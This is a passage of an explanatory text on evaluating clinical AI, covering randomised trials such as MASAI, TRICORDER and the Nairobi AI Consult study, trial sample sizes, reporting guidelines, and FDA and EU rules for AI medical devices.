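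Hospitals can get better evidence without a full trial by introducing the model on some wards first and comparing them with the others over the same months. This accounts for changes that affect the whole hospital, such as a bad flu season, but not for differences between the wards. The wards that volunteer to go first may have the keenest staff, for example. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) accepts such comparisons in routine use but recommends randomisation where feasible, so that chance decides which patients or wards get the model.

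## Randomised trials of clinical AI

In a large trial, randomisation makes the groups with and without the model alike in age, severity of illness and anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody recorded. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from using the model.

### Why an accurate model may not help

An alert helps a patient only if doctors had not already suspected the condition, staff act on the alert, and earlier treatment improves the outcome. The invented sepsis score in the first section flagged 24 of the 40 patients with sepsis among 1,000. Suppose doctors already suspected sepsis in 14 of those 24. Suppose also that staff act on the alert for six of the other ten, and that earlier treatment saves one in 20 such patients. The score would then prevent 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients and raise 96 false alarms. A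 more accurate model might do no better, because doctors could already have noticed the extra cases it found.

False alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, and the absence of an alert may reassure a doctor who was right to worry.

Even when staff respond well, the effect on patients can be hard to detect. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Taiwanese trial of alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors who received the alerts diagnosed the condition at a 40% higher rate and prescribed anti-clotting drugs at an 85% higher rate. Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial had only 520 patients, far too few to detect a realistic difference.

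### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest participants, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups. Suppose sepsis alerts cut the average wait for antibiotics from three hours to two. If doctors learn from the alerts and start treating their other patients half an hour sooner as well, the trial will measure only half of the real effect, a problem called contamination. The trial can also overstate the benefit if nurses hurry to flagged patients and leave the others waiting, because care in the comparison group then gets worse.

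In a trial that randomises clinicians, each one works either with the model or without it. Contamination between the groups can still occur, because colleagues discuss cases and a patient may see more than one clinician.

Randomising whole wards, practices or hospitals prevents most of this but requires more patients. People treated in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial with *m* patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients, the same formula as for multiple images of one person. Staff also know which group their hospital is in before they enrol anyone, and may enrol different kinds of patient as a result.

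### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the AI group, a model used each woman's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read her images, and also marked suspicious areas. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

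Detecting more cancers is not necessarily good for patients, because some would never have caused trouble. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which screening missed and which came to light before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported these final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
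|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just within that margin. The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The difference in aggressive cancers in ICT&health's headline could also be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 43 to 59 would occur about one time in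 seven even if AI made no difference.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have made the women ill. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out whether fewer of them die. The reduction in work, with no sign of worse results, is already a good reason for a health service short of radiologists to consider the model.

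### Alerts that reduced deaths and strokes

A few trials have measured serious outcomes. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes one in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

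That interval only just excludes no effect. The benefit was concentrated in patients the model rated as high risk, as expected, since only they triggered warnings. Among them, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, which also notes that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. A twelvefold reduction is implausibly large for a warning message, so chance probably explains part of it.

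*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) randomised 77 hospitals in China with 21,603 stroke patients. The software analysed brain scans, suggested a cause for the stroke and recommended treatments from clinical guidelines. Over three months, patients at hospitals with the software had a 26% lower rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease (confidence interval 7% to 42%). This is among the best evidence that clinical AI can help patients. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the image analysis and how much from reminding doctors of the guidelines, which ordinary software could also do.

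A smaller American trial tested a sepsis alert on 598 emergency patients at one hospital. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The system also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model and the pharmacist.

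### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

The TRICORDER trial randomised 205 British general practices, with about 1.55 million registered patients, to receive an electronic stethoscope or not (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and three models then check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

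In August 2025 the BBC and the *Guardian* had already reported a different result, that patients examined with the stethoscope were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this figure came from the same trial but from a comparison that ignored the randomisation. The researchers had compared patients whom doctors examined with the device to apparently similar patients in the other practices, and found 2.33 times as many diagnoses among those examined. They could link records for only about half of the examined patients.

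Doctors are more likely to use a heart-testing device when they suspect heart trouble, so the patients examined with it would probably have had more diagnoses anyway. A reader commenting on the post points out that these patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences but couldn't account for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by keeping every practice in its randomly assigned group.

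The randomised comparison also dilutes any effect of the device, because it averages over everyone who could have had the examination. Practices recorded 12,725 examinations for 701,933 registered patients, so the device reached at most 1.8% of them. If those examined had an average rate of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the total by about 2.4%. Their rate was probably well above average, so the expected rise is larger. The randomised comparison is compatible with a rise of only up to about 2%. The device therefore seems unlikely to have doubled diagnoses among the patients examined, though a smaller benefit for them remains possible.

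*AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, from Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported the trial, attributes the overall result to low use. Some doctors used the device less over time because it added steps to each consultation and did not connect well with practices' record systems, problems that a more accurate model would not have solved.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

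Most tests of language models use written cases. A trial at Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, is one of the first to test whether a language model improves patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The clinics' tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes as the clinician types them and warn of possible mistakes.

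An earlier study of the tool, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Devex recounts that it received wide press attention for reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors. The study measured errors in care but did not establish whether patients recovered any better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, put this to the test in 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The researchers judged that an officer could not realistically switch the tool's influence on and off between patients. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. An expert panel then decided which of them had suffered treatment failure within 14 days:

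| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The raw percentages slightly favoured the group without AI, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, and at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, comparing officers within each clinic would reverse the result. Such an imbalance can happen when a trial randomises only about a hundred clinicians.

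The tool improved the written records of consultations. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Several things may explain why this did not reduce treatment failures. About 98% of patients did well without the tool, so there was little room for improvement. Antibiotic prescribing for fever hardly changed. Officers also often did not fully follow good advice. Of 1,000 of the most serious warnings, the panel judged 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 195 in full and 573 in part.

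The trial may also have failed to detect some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her notice a baby's heart defect. A missed defect might well not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. But a story like this can't show how often the tool makes such a difference, or how often it misleads someone.

Contamination probably weakened the comparison too, because officers in both groups shared buildings and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible, with estimates ranging from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

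A 2026 trial in Ong and colleagues' review tested whether a language model helped cardiologists assess 107 people for inherited heart muscle disease. Specialists preferred the assessments made with the model in 46.7% of cases and those made without it in 32.7%. As in Nairobi, experts preferred the work done with a model, but this trial did not measure whether patients fared better.

### How often trials are positive

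Most published trials of clinical AI report positive results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 trials published up to 2025 and classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Ong and colleagues reviewed 31 heart-disease trials, of which 22 were positive. An older review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues), found that 81% of 86 trials were positive.

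These figures are weak evidence of how often AI helps patients, because most of the trials measured outcomes that are easier to improve than patients' health. Only three of the 31 heart-disease trials had a serious clinical event as their main outcome (death, new vascular events and the return of an irregular heartbeat). All three were positive, which is encouraging, but the other positive results were mainly for outcomes such as new diagnoses and faster procedures. All six trials that measured procedure time found an improvement. In 12 of the trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review, the comparison group received nothing or went on a waiting list, which is an easy standard to beat.

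Thirteen of the heart-disease trials were single-centre, as were 63% of the trials in the older review. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 to be at low risk of bias. There were too few comparable results to test for publication bias, so it is unknown how many disappointing trials went unpublished.

Taj and colleagues found that measures of care, such as time to antibiotics, improved consistently across nine studies of AI in live use on general medical patients. Four of the studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

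### How large a trial must be

Trials of serious outcomes are rare partly because of their size. To compare two death rates, researchers can estimate the number of patients they need in each group with

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates without and with the model;
- 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level;
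- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |
| 2% | 1.97% | 3.4 million |

The last row is for the hypothetical sepsis score, which prevents 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients at a hospital where 2% of patients die. That trial would be too large to run in practice. Contamination increases the number of patients needed because it shrinks the measured difference, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the number. Randomising whole hospitals also increases it. With 280 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same hospital, the 13,500 in the second row becomes about 51,000.

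The Taiwanese ECG trial had about 8,000 patients per group. It would have needed about 12,100 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 4.3% to 3.6%, so its actual chance was only around 60%. Trials with too few patients tend to overestimate an effect when they do find a significant one, so the real benefit may be smaller than the published one. Simulations for the Nairobi clinics suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

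Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026), in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, found this calculation in only 51 of 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools.

### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

Because a full trial is expensive and would be wasted if staff abandoned the model after a month, researchers can first run a small live study to see whether staff keep using it. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for such studies, which come between silent evaluation and a full trial, when a few clinicians begin using a model on real patients. Researchers following it report who used the model, how often they agreed with it, what errors and safety problems occurred, and what the team changed during the study. The study of Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics was of this kind, and it revealed the problems with dark rooms and slow internet connections.

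CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on AI to the general guideline for reporting randomised trials. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol that researchers write before the trial, as Baydili and colleagues note. Researchers following CONSORT-AI state which version of the model they tested, how they selected its input data and handled poor-quality inputs, how clinicians used its output, and what mistakes it made. Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial.

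Most trials fall well short of this. The typical heart-disease trial in Ong and colleagues' review reported 57% of the 14 items, and none reported them all. Ten of the 31 trials did not specify the type of algorithm tested. Like TRIPOD+AI, both guidelines cover only what researchers report, not the quality of the study.

### Whether to require trials

The argument for requiring trials is that other kinds of evidence have so often misled people. In the TRICORDER study, for example, the randomised and non-randomised comparisons disagreed. Yet very few authorised devices have been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes the work of researchers who want the American regulator to require a registered prospective trial before it clears any AI device of moderate or high risk. They also want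 insurers to tie payment to proven benefit.

The usual objection to trials is that models change faster than trials finish. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results came out almost five years later. The Nairobi trial was much quicker, but by the time its results appeared in 2026, OpenAI had released several models newer than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result applies to one version at one time.

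Much of what a trial finds can still apply after the model is updated, because it concerns people and routines that a new version may not change. Doctors stopped using the AI stethoscope because it slowed them down, and Kenyan clinical officers disregarded warnings that were mostly sound. The length of a trial also depends more on the outcome it measures than on randomisation, and the randomised trial in Nairobi took only 12 weeks to recruit its patients.

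Researchers can make trials cheaper by building them into routine care. TRICORDER took its outcomes from existing National Health Service records, which let it cover so many people. Researchers can also introduce the model ward by ward in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. A hospital with 12 wards could start with three and add three more each quarter, comparing the wards that have the model with those still waiting. One such trial in Ong and colleagues' review tested software that finds blocked arteries in the brain, and treatment began 11 minutes sooner with it. Because more wards have the model as time passes, researchers must separate its effect from any general improvement in care. The comparison also ends once the last wards start.

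Developers could also update the model during such a trial while the wards stay in their assigned groups. The trial would then test the service that a hospital buys, including updates, but it could not show which version of the model produced any benefit.

Requiring a randomised trial for every clinical AI model would still be excessive. If software only measures the heart faster on an ultrasound scan, testing its accuracy and speed covers most of what matters. A trial is most justified when a model changes who gets treated and both missed cases and needless treatment can do serious harm.

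### Whether a trial's result carries over

A trial result can fail to generalise just as a model can, because it depends on local care as well as on the model's accuracy. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The Chinese stroke software recommended guideline treatments, so it is less useful to hospitals where nearly all patients already get them. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports that the researchers see particular promise for regions with few resources. Penda Health already audited its clinicians regularly, and Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards.

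Even if a model has the same relative effect everywhere, its absolute benefit depends on the patients' risk without it. A model that cuts deaths by a tenth saves 10 patients in 1,000 where 10% would have died, but only 2 in 1,000 where 2% would have. The number of false alarms might be much the same in both places.

Trials of similar tools have produced different results. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes an American trial that randomised 120 primary care teams to test a model that screens ordinary ECGs for a weak heart. Teams with the model found the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. When Ong and colleagues combined this trial with similar ones in Taiwan and Nigeria, detection was 36% higher with AI. TRICORDER, the British trial, found no increase, but it tested a stethoscope, so it was not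 an exact repeat. Exact repeats are rare, and no two of the 54 trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review tested the same system in the same clinical setting.

Few hospitals could repeat a trial, but they can check whether the conditions behind its result hold locally. A hospital considering the ECG alerts, for example, could test the model on its own tracings, and check how many high-risk patients its doctors already recognise and whether it has the staff and beds to act on a warning. If its doctors already recognise most of these patients, the hospital should expect a smaller benefit than in Taiwan, however accurate the model is.

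## What regulators require, and the evidence behind authorised devices

American companies rarely have to run a randomised trial before they sell a clinical AI model, and for some models they don't have to show the regulator any evidence. How much evidence they must show depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device and how closely it resembles a device already on sale.

### Which software counts as a device

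The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and how people use the software matters less. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although many Americans use chatbots to try to diagnose themselves. The agency also chooses not to regulate some low-risk tools that meet the definition of a device. This policy is called "enforcement discretion", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

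In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including billing systems and some programs that support medical decisions. A decision-support program is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
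- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An image classifier fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third.

In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on how it applies these conditions. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Software that raises an alarm about an emergency such as a stroke or sepsis still counts as a device, because a doctor has no time to check its reasoning. Hospitals nonetheless used sepsis alerts, including Epic's, for years without the FDA reviewing them as devices. The FDA first authorised an AI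 sepsis tool, made by another company, in 2024.

The fourth condition gives weak protection against the failures described in earlier sections. A doctor who sees that a heart-risk score used age, blood pressure and cholesterol can check whether the entries are right, but not whether the weights suit the hospital's patients. For example, a list of inputs would not have shown that one of the two British heart scores in the first section overestimated risk.

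### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate need not use AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). AI software that measures the heart on an ultrasound scan could therefore cite as its predicate an older program in which a technician traced the outline by hand.

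This route compares one product with another rather than comparing care with and without the product, so clearance is not evidence that patients benefit. The route can also let performance decline gradually. Suppose a device detects 90% of fractures and reviewers accept a successor that detects 88% as close enough. If each of the next three generations loses two more points, the last detects 82%, although each loss looked small. Reviewers can prevent this by also holding every device to a fixed minimum.

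A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

The FDA can also clear products that use language models through the 510(k) route, as it did with UpDoc in December 2025. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares such applications, UpDoc performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. Testers can check a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than free-form advice.

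### The evidence the FDA asks for

The January 2025 draft guidance is the FDA's fullest account of the evidence it would like to see for AI devices in general. Its main recommendations on validation are:

| Subject | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Sites | Test data from sites not used for training; at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate |
| Independence | Controls that keep the test data away from the developers |
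| Sample size | A justification showing that the study has enough statistical power |
| Success criteria | Goals set before the results are known, with a clinical reason for each |
| Patient groups | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and features of the disease |
| Sites and equipment | Results by clinical site and by equipment, such as the brand of camera |

A company that follows this advice will have validated its model externally and checked for some of the differences between sites and scanners that cause models to fail. The FDA describes the same danger of shortcuts, such as a model that learns to associate rulers with melanoma because doctors had placed them in the melanoma pictures.

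Testing a model at three sites is better than testing it at one, but it can easily miss a serious problem. If a model fails at one hospital in five, there is about an even chance that it will work at all three hospitals in the study (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Companies usually have to show that the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, meets the success criterion. If the goal is a sensitivity above 80%, a model that detects 18 of 20 cases fails, while one that detects 180 of 200 succeeds, because the larger study has a narrower interval.

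The advice on patient groups is less strict. The FDA expects a company to include enough patients from a group for a statistically reliable result only if the company makes a specific claim about that group. For other groups, it asks for "reasonable numbers of patients". A company could therefore report a sensitivity based on 20 people from one ethnic group and argue that it had followed the advice.

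Some other recommendations address faults that earlier sections found in published studies. Companies should process test data only in ways that reflect real use. For example, they should discard blurred images only if the finished device would also reject them. They should explain how clinicians decided on each patient's true diagnosis and how often those clinicians disagreed. For devices that help doctors read images, the main test is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the device. Calibration gets less attention. The FDA lists it among the analyses a prognostic model may need.

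The agency also says that a company testing on patients from abroad should explain how they compare with American patients in disease, treatment and background, and that AI devices may need a higher share of American data than other devices do. This is a sensible precaution against dataset shift, but two American hospitals can differ as much as hospitals in different countries, so American data doesn't remove the need for results from each site.

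None of this is binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means the agency recommends something, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. The document was also still a draft when its status was last clear. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which lists what the agency's device centre planned to publish in the year to September 2026, puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the centre will finish if resources allow.

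### Changing a model after clearance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. This rule works poorly for models that need retraining as patients and treatments change, because a company might leave a deteriorating model unchanged to avoid the paperwork.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for changes to a device in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. FDA staff review the plan with the original application, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if the new version does at least as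 well as the old one on a specified test. The company would need a new application to extend a model cleared for adults to children, unless the plan already covered that change.

The plan is only as good as the test that each new version must pass. Suppose a version passes if it detects at least 85% of 200 stored cases. A version with a true sensitivity of only 80% has a little under a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%, or somewhat less if the versions make similar mistakes. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients for each release. Data from the original test patients also become less useful every year, because they can't reveal changes in the patients the model is now used on.

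The FDA approved the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised it to do so, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

A fixed test is less suitable for a chatbot, because no set of cases covers everything people might ask it. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in the rules, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

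The paper suggests judging risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to taking action with or without a clinician's supervision. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples:

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
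| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust an insulin dose |
| Acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its risk. Advice to patients may count as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

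For testing before sale, the FDA borrows from medical licensing, which does not test doctors on every case they will meet. In the first stage, benchmarking, the company runs the product through large sets of standard tests. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, with extra tests for software that plans and carries out several steps. The company would test the finished product because prompts, safeguards and the user interface can all change how the underlying language model behaves.

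Several of the proposed tests target weaknesses researchers have already found in chatbots. Testers would reword questions, reorder the information and repeat the same case to see whether the answer changes. They would also vary patients' dialect and literacy. They would count both missing emergencies and sending everyone to the emergency department as failures. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the written cases described earlier. The paper also acknowledges that a model may have seen public test questions during training.

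The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check how the product works with real or realistic patients. According to Innolitics, the paper lists five methods in increasing order of rigour:

1. testing on past patients' data;
2. running the product silently on current patients;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. asking clinicians to judge the product's answers in real cases;
5. a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

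Not every product would need a prospective study. The order of the methods is debatable here. A silent evaluation can't reveal the misunderstandings that Bean and colleagues found between chatbots and the public, because nobody sees the answers. Testing with actors can reveal some of them, so a company whose chatbot advises the public could learn more from that than from a much larger silent evaluation.

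The results will also depend on what the company compares its product with. The FDA asks whether the standard should be a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care patients would get without the product, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A chatbot that is worse than a specialist could still help people who would otherwise face that wait or get no care. Wilson Sonsini notes that, for some products, the test would cover the person and the software working together.

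Many companies build their products on someone else's language model, which the developer may update without asking them. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such updates and respond to them. It also suggests that model developers could give it confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their own applications.

Covington points out that the paper does not settle which products are devices, how much testing each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to the existing device classes. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

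### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring covers the patients and versions that matter and catches failures nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of these studies can bankrupt companies. Innolitics makes its money from companies that want clearance, but the scientific part of its argument has merit, since performance varies between hospitals and over time.

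However, monitoring can find a danger only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 500 and handles 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review a random 200 conversations each month, they will take two and a half months on average to see the first dangerous one, and by then about 500 people will have received such advice. A test of 1,500 realistic conversations before sale would have had a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous conversation. Accepting less testing before sale in return for monitoring afterwards makes more sense for rare or unforeseeable faults, which no affordable test before sale would find, than for common ones.

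Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, doubts that the FDA would do this in practice. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she writes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill gaps in the evidence, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also sees little new in the proposed testing, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. In her view, the paper does not address the more basic question of how a company should set pass marks for software whose output varies.

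The agency had received more than 500 comments by the time of *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Organisations of doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for faults in the model itself, but a company can't see from its own offices that a hospital's laboratory has renamed a test or that its nurses ignore the alerts.

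The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and developers of language models, supports the two axes but is concerned about how the FDA would use them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small difference in risk category brought much heavier requirements, companies would design products to avoid the higher category. The Chamber wants clear criteria with worked examples. It objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it, and it opposes broad claims of "competency", preferring tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

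That last objection fits the evidence well, since chatbots' exam scores were a poor predictor of how well their users did. The FDA's benchmarks would test many separate tasks, so the disagreement is partly about the label. The label still matters, because companies could easily use a word such as "competent" in advertising.

Comments on earlier FDA consultations were similarly divided. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the agency that extra monitoring rules for AI could duplicate existing ones and that no single approach suits every device, according to MedTech Dive. The consumer group Public Citizen asked for stricter requirements, including information on how often a product is likely to produce false content. In early 2025, RAPS reported that the American College of Radiology also thought the existing rules inadequate and wanted new routes to market for generative AI, while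 AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient.

### Clinical evaluation and the AI Act in Europe

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Its maker therefore needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check devices.

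The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. For a sepsis score, the manufacturer would have to show that the inputs are associated with sepsis, that the software calculates the score correctly and reliably, and that the score identifies sepsis in the patients it is meant for. The evidence can come from published research, a similar device or the manufacturer's own studies, and need not include a randomised trial. The manufacturer must keep updating the evaluation with data collected after sale. This resembles the repeated testing that some researchers recommend, but it does not guarantee that anyone tests the model at a particular hospital, because the duty falls on the manufacturer.

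The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for makers of AI devices that need a notified body's certificate, because it classes these devices as high-risk. Makers must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and logs, tell users about the device's accuracy and limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. The duty most relevant to generalisation is that training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical and other settings where the product will be used. The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals or patients, so the effect will depend on technical standards and on how strictly notified bodies interpret them.

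These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date from August 2027. Products on sale by the 2028 deadline will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

European law lets a hospital make and use its own device, including an AI model, without involving a notified body if the hospital has suitable quality controls, can justify why no product on the market meets its patients' needs equally well, and does not pass the device to another organisation. This exemption suits a model trained on local patients, since it is not used elsewhere. But the team that built the model may also be the only one to test it, and will be tempted to rely on the kind of internal validation that makes small models look excellent.

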